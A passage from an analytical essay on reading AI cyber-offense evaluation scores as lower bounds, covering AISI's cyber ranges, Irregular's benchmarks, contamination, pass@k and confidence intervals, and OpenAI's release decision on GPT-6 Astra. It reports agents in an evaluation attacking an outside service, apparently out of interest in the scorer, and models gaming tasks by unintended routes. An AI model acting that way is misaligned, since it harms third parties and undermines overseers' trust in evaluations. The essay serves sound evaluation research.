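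Counting completed steps gives more detail than a pass or a fail. McFadyen and colleagues divide the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine groups, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. But an average over steps can mislead. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, three of which reached the end. The other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, which means much of the evidence about the last third of the attack comes from those three attempts.

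Testers can get around this by starting some runs at a later stage of the attack. Mathur reports that AISI plans to do this in the next version of its Zero Energy range, with one starting position outside the network and one inside. Tests like ExploitGym also skip an early step, by giving the model the flaw. The best argument for them is that a failure can't be due to poor discovery, so the score reflects skill at exploitation more directly.

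Separate tests of each stage can't replace a test of the whole attack, though. If the stages were independent, a model that passes each of five stages 80% of the time in isolation would complete all five in sequence 33% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because in a real attack the model has to work out for itself what an earlier stage produced and how to use it. It could also be higher, because a model that fails with one approach can often go back and try another.

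### Networks without defenders

None of the nine tests clearly measures whether a model can avoid detection. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, so a model's score doesn't depend on how detectable its activity is. Since the model has no reason to hide its activity, the records of its attempts don't show how well it could do so. AISI's later Zero Energy range had automated protection but no security team, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

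An attack that succeeds in an undefended network may fail in a defended one, even against the same machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against several simulated networks, first without opposition and then with AI defenders that could secure machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. Depending on the network, the attacker captured between 41% and 100% of the targets without defenders and between 0% and 55% with them.

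| Network | Without defenders | With AI defenders |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All flags | No flags, under the best defensive strategy |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All flags | No flags, under the best defensive strategy |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network exercise | Most machines | 45% fewer machines, and progress three times slower |

These results support AISI's warning that its ranges are easier than real networks, but they don't show how well the attacker could hide, because repairing a flaw stops an attacker whether or not anyone has noticed the intrusion. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute part of the defence in the military exercise to protections that were in place before the exercise began. On MHBench, the defenders took between 3 and 15 minutes to secure the machines, and attacks were limited to 60 minutes. A defence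 that only delayed the attacker by an hour would have produced the same zero as one that made the attack impossible.

The outcome also depends heavily on the defender. In the company network, the smaller model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number it took with no defender. A score from a defended range therefore depends on both the attacking and defending models, and a tester who reports it has to specify both.

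Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to stay difficult as models improve, because the same advances will help attackers and defenders. Their results cast some doubt on this, since alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench but defended as well as Opus 4.6. Attack and defence skills therefore don't always go together, and if attack improved faster than defence, these ranges would saturate like any others. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, and for the company that supplied two of the exercises, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

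### What one average conceals

Results on a test that does include evasion vary widely by skill. Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Atomic Challenges, a suite of 22 short tasks in three categories.

| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
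| Plain average of the three | 77% | 84% |

The last row is the average of the other three, with each category weighted equally. Astra succeeded every time in two categories and about half the time in the third, where it was hardly better than its predecessor. A reader who saw only the average could conclude that the model was good at everything and steadily improving.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Because it never failed in the first two categories, both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. The 52% evasion score therefore averages two tasks Astra never solved with others on which it did considerably better. Whether a defender should be reassured depends on what those two tasks involve, which Irregular does not describe.

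An average is the wrong way to combine the scores for an attacker who needs all three skills, because it lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. In a defended network, excellent exploitation may be of little use once the security team has seen the intruder. If an attack required one success in each category, and the successes were independent, Astra would complete it 52% of the time and Sol about 41%. Against an organisation that does no monitoring, evasion hardly matters, and the two scores of 100% describe the danger better.

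Irregular's longer tests cover some of what the short tasks leave out. On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Much of the improvement therefore appeared in long attacks. The short tasks could no longer measure improvement well because both models scored close to the maximum in two of the three categories.

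### The model alone, or with a person

In all nine tests, the model works alone. Real attackers may well work alongside it, choosing targets, correcting its mistakes and doing the parts it handles badly. With the same budget, a person and the model together can do at least as well as the model alone, because the person can always choose not to intervene. The model's score is therefore a lower bound on what the pair could score, though the pair may score much higher.

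The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored zero on Cooling Tower when working alone, but a person who could get through the office part might have handed the industrial part to the model. A skilled attacker may need help with only one stage, and a model that can't finish any range could still save that attacker weeks of work. An unskilled attacker depends much more on what the model can do unaided, so the solo score is a better guide in that case.

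To measure this help, testers must recruit people, give only some of them the model, and compare the results. They also need separate groups of beginners and experts, because the help may differ between them. This takes far more time than running a model overnight, and evaluators seldom do it for cyberattacks. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although it noted that a person steering them might improve their results. AISI has also published a framework for measuring how models assist people in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, but it covers help given as text, not attacks that a person and a model carry out together on a network.

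### When the scale stops

Tests can also leave out hard tasks. A test can include every stage of an attack but only easy examples of each, so that strong models all score near the maximum. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solves 93% of Cybench tasks on a single attempt. C, the best rate that any protocol could achieve on those tasks, can therefore be at most 7 percentage points higher. The score is a tight lower bound for those tasks, but the model's ability on harder ones remains uncertain.

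AISI expresses a task's difficulty as the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 80%. To estimate it, AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in a set of short, self-contained exercises, runs the models, and looks at how success declines as tasks get longer. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

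A common way to get from success rates to a horizon is to fit a curve such as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p(t) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a human t hours, h is the length at which this chance is 50%, and β, a positive number, sets how quickly success declines. Setting p(t) to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

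With a midpoint h of 4 hours and a slope β of 1, the 80% horizon is 1 hour. With a gentler slope of 0.5, it is 15 minutes. The horizon therefore depends on both the midpoint and the slope. Estimating either one requires tasks that the model sometimes fails.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. To check whether any single model was responsible for the newer estimate, AISI left out one model at a time, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI says it can't yet tell whether they mark a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

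Other estimates of recent progress are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI puts the figure for software engineering tasks at 4.2 months, using results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These studies use much of the same method and many of the same models, so they are not fully independent, but they make it unlikely that AISI's result comes only from its choice of tasks.

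A more basic problem with the estimate for the newest models is that AISI's tasks are too short. Mythos Preview never failed the six longest, which take humans between 8 and 12 hours. A model that always solves the 12-hour task would get the same result whether it could manage tasks of 15 hours or 150.

If a model succeeds at every task, its results put no upper limit on its horizon h. The probability of succeeding at them all is the product of p(t) over the tasks, and every factor grows as h grows, so a longer horizon always fits the data better. Mythos Preview solves nearly all the longest tasks in the suite, so the upper error bar on AISI's estimate is very large. The lower end of the estimate is more certain, because a model with a short horizon would have been very unlikely to solve so many long tasks.

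AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, it reports, success rates are otherwise too high to calculate horizons. The limit makes models fail often enough for the curve to have a slope, but it also lowers the horizon and, like any small fixed budget, may make progress look slower than it is.

The human task times used to measure a model's time horizon are also uncertain, because AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks and experts differ in speed. If those tasks really take humans twice as long as AISI estimates, the horizon of a model at that end of the scale would be about twice as long, a difference equal to 4.7 months of progress. A long horizon also doesn't make up for the untested stages in the table of attack stages. A model that reliably solves 12-hour exercises has shown persistence and skill, but the exercises didn't require it to stay hidden.

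### Real software instead of planted flaws

Evaluators can extend the scale by no longer building targets with known solutions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark made from real phones, databases, software libraries and online services, with no planted flaws. Each task specifies the system, the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, and lets the model choose the route. The model succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that only the intended security breach would reveal.

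The benchmark also records partial progress. For example, the testers install an app with a unique name on a phone and give the model access only through the browser, which has no legitimate way to learn what else is installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal. This makes stalled runs less of a problem, because a failed attempt can still show an intermediate skill.

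Success on such a task is strong evidence because the target is software that people use, but the test configuration can still leave out part of a real attack. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and used it to take control of the database server, including on the latest release available at the time. It also gained control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the barrier that normally confines such an intrusion. An attack on an ordinary installation would also have required a way through that barrier.

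An important advantage of planted flaws is that their designers know the task has a solution and roughly how hard it is. Irregular has to predict difficulty in advance, from factors such as the complexity of the code and the strength of its defences, and sorts the tasks into four bands.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
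| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 tasks | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

The first three difficulty bands don't seem to be in the right order. Sol did about equally well on all of them, and Astra solved more Hard tasks than Medium ones. Irregular expects individual difficulty predictions to be inaccurate and corrects them after the runs, but this problem affects whole bands. Features that make a system hard for a human expert may matter less to a model. Until the predictions improve, "Astra solves 39% of Hard tasks" is a weaker claim than it sounds, though the overall rise from 34 to 86 doesn't depend on the labels.

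The zeros in the Elite band could mean that both models lack the skill, or that some of these systems have no flaw that anyone could exploit from the given starting position. Planting a flaw would let the designer rule out the second explanation. Irregular concludes that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, which is accurate for these attempts but doesn't establish that the model could never succeed.

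The biggest drawback is that the tests are hard to repeat, because software gets updated and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore freezes each version of the benchmark as a snapshot, which records the tasks, software versions, scoring rules and date. Models tested on the same snapshot at different times still can't be compared fairly. If someone publishes a flaw after the first test, a newer model may have learned about it in training, and its score would then partly reflect memory rather than discovery. For this reason, Irregular requires that compared models be tested on the same snapshot at the same time. According to its report on Astra, both models were tested on the same snapshot, but the report doesn't give the dates of the runs.

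Remembering known flaws can't explain all of Astra's lead, because Astra found several flaws that were new to everyone and that Sol had missed. Irregular reports these flaws to the affected companies, which can then fix them, but once the details are public, the same flaws can't be used to test discovery again. A tester who wants to check Astra's result a year later will have to choose between old software with known flaws and new software that may be harder or easier to attack.

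## When does a score overstate what the model can do?

A model that remembers a published flaw can get credit for discovering it. Scores are also too high when the test is easier than its description, when the scorer accepts the wrong kind of success, or when a few lucky runs are treated as a reliable success rate. In these cases, the claim that the score is a lower bound is false as stated, although a narrower claim is often still true. For example, results from AISI's hardest cyber range so far are a lower bound for one claim but not for a similar-sounding one.

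### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

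Help Net Security describes a network in three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software on the machines. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems, which it proves by recovering a secret belonging to their administrator account. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

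| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI tested a pre-release version of this model from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards off (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

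The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and saying that the models can probably do more than it had shown. AISI based this on how the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in any earlier range. It also expects that a better scaffold or a bigger budget could improve the results.

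Every completed run on this range succeeded, so the success rate cannot rise any further. Any hidden capability would have to show up as shorter and cheaper runs, or as success on harder networks. AISI's inference is plausible, but a model can do original research and still be close to its limit, and only a harder test would show whether this one is.

### What the router fault changed

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. They were meant to take over machines on the outer edge of the network first. AISI says the models therefore began from "assumed compromise", meaning the test started as if an intruder had already got in, although the models still had no login credentials.

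The results support some claims about the Astra models as lower bounds, but not others.

| Claim | Do the results set a floor? |
|---|---|
| They can take over the research systems from the access that the faulty router gave them | Yes |
| They can do so from outside, with the router working as intended | No |
| They can do so with all the usual Windows protections on | No |
| They can do so while a security team responds to alerts | No |

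Breaking in from outside takes an extra stage, which no run tested. The results don't rule out that the models would always fail at this stage, so the lower bound they set on the success rate for the whole attack is zero. The true rate may well be high, given how well the models handled the rest of the network, but the runs did not measure it.

The models took over the network AISI had built, so the first row of the table holds without reservation. They used a mistake in the network to do it, but real networks also contain mistakes, and it is fair to count exploiting one as part of an attacker's skill. The fault matters because people quote the result as a success against a hardened network, and the network was less hardened than its design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, partly from a second-hand summary, that the NCSC's review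 of the design found no complete route to the goal and that AISI's own checks missed the router fault. We therefore still don't know how hard the intended network would have been to break.

AISI had also turned off several Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they did not work well in the simulation's nested virtual machines. Credential Guard makes it harder for an intruder who controls one machine to steal login secrets and use them on others. The models might have succeeded with these protections on, but AISI did not test this. The software also lacked security fixes issued since the start of September, more than two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

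The lack of human responders affects the two Astra models differently, because one took nearly three times as long as the other. If a hypothetical security team had a 5% chance each hour of noticing and removing the intruder, a 15.4-hour attack would finish without being stopped 45% of the time, and a 42.6-hour attack only 11% of the time. Two models with perfect scores on the undefended range could therefore pose quite different risks to a defended network.

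In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also warns that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The range was thus easier than designed but perhaps harder than an average company network, so a success rate on it could overstate or understate what a model could do against a given organisation.

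"Hardened" also has no fixed meaning. AISI uses it for a whole network that follows good defensive practice. Irregular used it for individual products, such as databases and phones, when it found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, since an attacker can compromise a network of well-configured machines without defeating its strongest component. But AISI's result does not set a lower bound for the kind of target on which Irregular's attempts failed.

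The comparison between models is more reliable. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access through the router, as seems likely, the fault alone wasn't enough to reach the goal, and the newer models' advantage is real. Infosecurity Magazine goes further and writes that the results reveal the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may turn out to be right, but the two models' results come from different tests. AISI had not run Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, only on an easier range, The Last Ones, in April. It plans to test other companies' models on Zero Energy later.

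### Solutions in the training data

Many cyber benchmarks use flaws that are already public, so a model can solve some tasks partly by recalling known solutions. Irregular calls this known-solution contamination. A score alone doesn't show how much of the success came from recall and how much from skill.

Let r be the share of tasks for which the model remembers a usable solution, and s its success rate on the rest. If remembered solutions always work, the score is

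$$S = r + (1-r)\,s$$

With r = 40% and s = 30%, the model scores 58%, nearly twice its success rate on unfamiliar tasks. The 58% is still a valid lower bound for attacks on flaws that were public before the model's training ended, because an attacker can use the model's memory too. It is much too high for flaws that nobody has written about.

A tester can look for this effect by comparing a model's scores on old flaws with its scores on flaws that became public after its training data ended. OpenAI made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months.

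Contamination could explain part of that 61-point drop, but probably not all of it. In the formula, a score of 100% with s = 39% requires r = 100%, so the model would have to remember a solution to at least every old flaw it could not have exploited by skill. That is possible for a benchmark of 41 well-documented flaws in one browser component, but surprising. OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old one no longer separated strong models, so the new tasks may be harder. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need old and new flaws of equal difficulty, matched, for example, by how long human experts take to exploit them.

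OpenAI also reports that during its test on recent flaws, the model found and used two that were previously unknown, so it can't have remembered them. Contamination is less of a worry for Zero Energy too, since AISI had never used the range before and no solution to it existed. The models may still have known about flaws in the range's ordinary software, especially since some of it was missing recent patches.

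### Hints and confirmation

A hint makes a score too high only for attackers who would not have the same information. ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw. Anyone can read a published patch, and many organisations take time to install one, so the score can be a lower bound for attacks on systems that are behind on updates, but not for attacks on flaws that nobody has patched yet.

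Some hints have no counterpart in a real attack. Mayoral-Vilches gave models the correct answer after each Cybench subtask, so a mistake on one subtask did not affect the others. For example, a model might always fail the first part of a four-part task but solve each of the other three when given the answer to the one before. It would score 75% with the answers supplied and zero without them, because it would never get past the first part. The 75% is informative about the model's separate skills, but the model would not complete any such attack on its own.

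AISI mentioned this kind of help when it first reported on Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so". Without those two conditions, the claim is no longer a sound lower bound, because it implies that the model can pick a target and get in on its own, which AISI did not test.

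Confirmation from the scorer is a less obvious kind of hint. If the software reports that an answer is wrong, the model can discard it and keep working. A model that has narrowed the possibilities to five equally likely answers has a 20% chance of success with one submission, but is certain to succeed with five submissions and a reply after each. Flags in a CTF are usually too long to guess, so the main benefit there is that the model doesn't stop early after mistaking a wrong flag for the right one.

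A score can overstate what a model can do if the test tells the model when its answer is correct. Real attackers get this confirmation only some of the time. An intruder who gains control of a machine can see that their commands work, but one who steals a document may not know whether it is the right one or a decoy, and someone searching for flaws has no scorer to confirm which of fifty suspicious findings are real. The AISI scores that McFadyen and colleagues analysed came with such feedback, so they may be too high for attacks in which success is hard to recognise. A tester could estimate the difference by running some attempts without feedback and counting only the first answer the model submits.

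### Successes by the wrong route

Cheating here means satisfying the scorer without doing the task. A model might find an answer that the testers left within reach by mistake, or interfere with the program that checks its work. In July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation attacked an outside service, and METR linked this behaviour to an interest in how the scorer worked. Each success gained by cheating raises the score without providing evidence of the skill being tested, so a score that includes many of them may not be a valid lower bound.

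A model can succeed by an unintended route without cheating. On ExploitGym, counting the 90 flags that GPT-5.5 recovered through a flaw other than the assigned one would have raised its score from 13.4% to 23.4%. The higher figure overstates how often the model can exploit a particular flaw, but a takeover is just as bad for the program's owner whichever flaw the model uses. If those 90 attacks would also work outside the test, 23.4% is a fair lower bound on how often the model can take over a program by any means.

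Testers therefore need to decide before the runs which claim the score should support, and then check the records of the successes against it. If they count every doubtful success as a failure, the score is a safer lower bound but may be too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one. Running the task again with the shortcut closed would show whether it could. AISI plans something similar for Zero Energy, whose next version will no longer give models the unintended access.

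### The best of many attempts

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt looks much stronger when the tester counts a task as solved if any of twelve attempts works. With independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}12 = 1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 0.72$$

The 72% is correct for an attacker who can try twelve times without consequences, but it overstates the model's chance of succeeding on a single attempt by a factor of seven.

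Working back from a pass@12 score to a single-attempt success rate is less certain, because success rates differ between tasks. If all tasks are equally hard, a pass@12 score of 72% implies a 10% chance of success per attempt. If the model always solves 72% of the tasks and never solves the others, its single-attempt rate is also 72%. Any rate between the two is possible, so a reader who sees only the pass@12 score can conclude only that the single-attempt rate is at least 10%.

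OpenAI reports both kinds of figure for SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

| Model | One attempt | Within four attempts | Expected within four if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

The last column applies 1 − (1 − p)⁴ to the single-attempt rate, which gives the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts at that rate. Sol's actual result is far below it, so Sol must fail some tasks nearly every time and solve others nearly every time, and extra attempts help little on such tasks. Astra gained almost as many points as Sol despite starting much closer to the maximum, so a larger share of its failures were probably bad luck that another try could fix.

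Defenders can greatly reduce a model's chance of success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 30% chance of alerting defenders who then lock the attacker out for good, the chance that one of up to twelve attempts succeeds falls from 72% to 27%. A pass@12 score measured on a range without defenders is therefore not a lower bound on this attacker's chance of success, even if the model and the machines are the same.

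The same effect applies to times and costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The Straits Times says the model needed "just over five hours", without mentioning that this was the fastest of twelve runs. The fastest run is a poor guide to how long the next attack will take, though defenders have good reason to care about it, since one quick intrusion can be enough.

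Choosing the best of several set-ups can also inflate a score, even when each score comes from single attempts. Suppose a tester tries five prompts, with ten attempts each, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. Each prompt has a 15% chance of producing five or more successes, so there is a 56% chance that at least one of them will. The tester could then report a score of 50% or higher for the "best prompt", even though all five are equally good.

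This complicates the advice to use the highest score as the lower bound. Trying several set-ups is still right, because one may really be better. But the score for the chosen set-up shouldn't come from the runs used to choose it. A tester who chooses a set-up using a few trial tasks, as Seah and colleagues suggest, can avoid this bias by scoring it only on new attempts at other tasks.

### Luck in small numbers of runs

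Cyber ranges are slow and expensive, so testers often report ten or twelve runs. With so few, the observed success rate can be far from the true one. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For x successes in n runs, the exact method finds its lower end p_L by solving

$$\sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p_L^{\,i}\,(1-p_L)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

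The lower end of the interval, p_L, is the true success rate at which a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would be equally rare. When all n runs succeed, the equation reduces to p_L^n = 0.025. For twelve successes in twelve runs, p_L is the twelfth root of 0.025, or about 74%.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
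|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones: 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones: 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy: 11 of 11 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy: 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |

The statistical floor is the lower end of the exact interval, which exceeds the true rate in at most 2.5% of tests. The observed rate can't serve as the floor because it is above the true rate about as often as below it. A tester who needs only a floor, and no upper limit, can accept a 5% risk of error, which raises the floor slightly, to 9% for 3 of 10 and 78% for 12 of 12.

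How interrupted runs are counted also affects the lower end of a score's interval. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth attempt at Zero Energy counts as a failure, the lower end of the interval for the model's success rate drops from 72% to 62%.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* presents the rise from 3 to 6 successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones as part of the largest gains in AISI's tests. By itself, the rise doesn't show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance would split their nine successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. It would take roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling apart true success rates of 30% and 60%.

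The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely, but overlap is not a reliable test of whether two rates differ. Comparing the two results directly is more sensitive. If the newer checkpoint had succeeded 9 times in 10, its interval would have run from 55% to nearly 100% and still overlapped with the earlier one's. Yet if both checkpoints had the same underlying success rate, a split as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time.

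Other results can strengthen a weak comparison. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did. That difference isn't convincing alone either, since chance would produce one as large about 21% of the time. But both differences favor the newer checkpoint. If the two checkpoints were equally good, one of them would have a combined lead this large across the two ranges only about 7% of the time, so the results together are moderate evidence of a real improvement.

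The gap on Zero Energy is much clearer. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed only three times, equally capable models would have a 1 in 455 chance of producing all three failures in Sol's runs and none in GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve. But the two Astra models' results don't show that either is more reliable.

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent attempts at the same task, and they cover only chance variation between attempts. The lower bound of 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore applies to further runs on Zero Energy, with the same router fault and the same protections off. It doesn't mean that the model could compromise 74% of hardened company networks. For an estimate of that share, the twelve runs count as a test of one network, and one success on one network gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval assumes that AISI drew the network at random from those that real companies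 use. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow the first interval, but only tests on more networks could narrow the second.

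## Can a lower bound justify releasing or restricting a model?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone has tested it on enough networks to know how it would do against a typical company. Several have set danger thresholds, capabilities that call for stronger safeguards. If a sound lower bound is above such a threshold, the model's full capability is too, and the developer has good reason to restrict the model. If the lower bound is below the threshold, the model may or may not be dangerous.

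How reassuring a low score is depends on how often the test would catch a dangerous model. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold. Let f be the chance that a model above the threshold nevertheless scores below it, for example because of a poor scaffold. If harmless models always score below the threshold, then after a low score the chance that the model is dangerous is

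$$P = \frac{0.3\,f}{0.3\,f + 0.7}$$

With f = 70%, a low score reduces the chance that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 23%. With f = 20%, the chance falls to 8%, which may still be too high. If releasing a dangerous model without restrictions would be 20 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, it is better to restrict the model whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 5%. The test would then have to catch at least 88% of dangerous models before a low score could justify unrestricted release. Nobody has measured this rate for current cyber tests.

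### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

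In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, would reach this level. According to OpenAI's system card, the company encrypted the model's checkpoints without waiting for proof, tightened access to them and began monitoring all work in which Astra models used tools. It paused any work that did not meet the new rules. Some training had already stopped for two weeks after the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One large training run did not resume until 28 August.

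On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the Critical level. Public benchmarks contributed less to this conclusion than Astra's scores on them suggest. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated that result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore also used a rebuilt version of the benchmark, with 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. In another new test, based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown.

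The evidence closest to the threshold came from attacks on a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts set the goal and watched for safety problems but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of the task. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

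These results are valid lower bounds for two products, but the first condition refers to "many" systems. Irregular's tests also turned up previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two teams used different targets and protocols, so this failure doesn't contradict OpenAI's successes, but it leaves some doubt about what counts as hardened. Outsiders can't resolve that doubt because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while their makers fix the flaws. OpenAI therefore had to use some judgement in declaring the threshold crossed, and it chose the more cautious reading.

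OpenAI still released Astra two days after the declaration, with stronger safeguards. It limited the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and plans to give defenders wider access later. The company expects the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work at first, which is one drawback of restricting a model.

Releasing a dangerous model behind safeguards requires a different argument, that attackers can't get past the safeguards. Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of capability, because someone else may succeed where the testers failed. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The deployed service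 has other protections, including classifiers and account checks, so the real chance should be lower, but it depends on attackers whose methods OpenAI has not seen.

### What a claim of inability has to show

A developer who wants to release a model without such safeguards has to argue that the model can't do serious harm even when skilled people use it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to make this argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. The template breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into smaller and smaller claims until tests or expert judgement can support each one.

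The case first separates conventional attacks, which resemble past ones, from novel attacks. No one can list the novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to revise the case or withdraw the model. For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a type of harm and a target. In the main example, the attacker is a technical person with no security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

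The developer can't test this directly, so it uses proxy tasks, such as one set of CTFs for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. The model fails the safety case if it raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how people in both tiers score without the model. For instance, if non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 35%, non-experts with the model would have to score below 35%.

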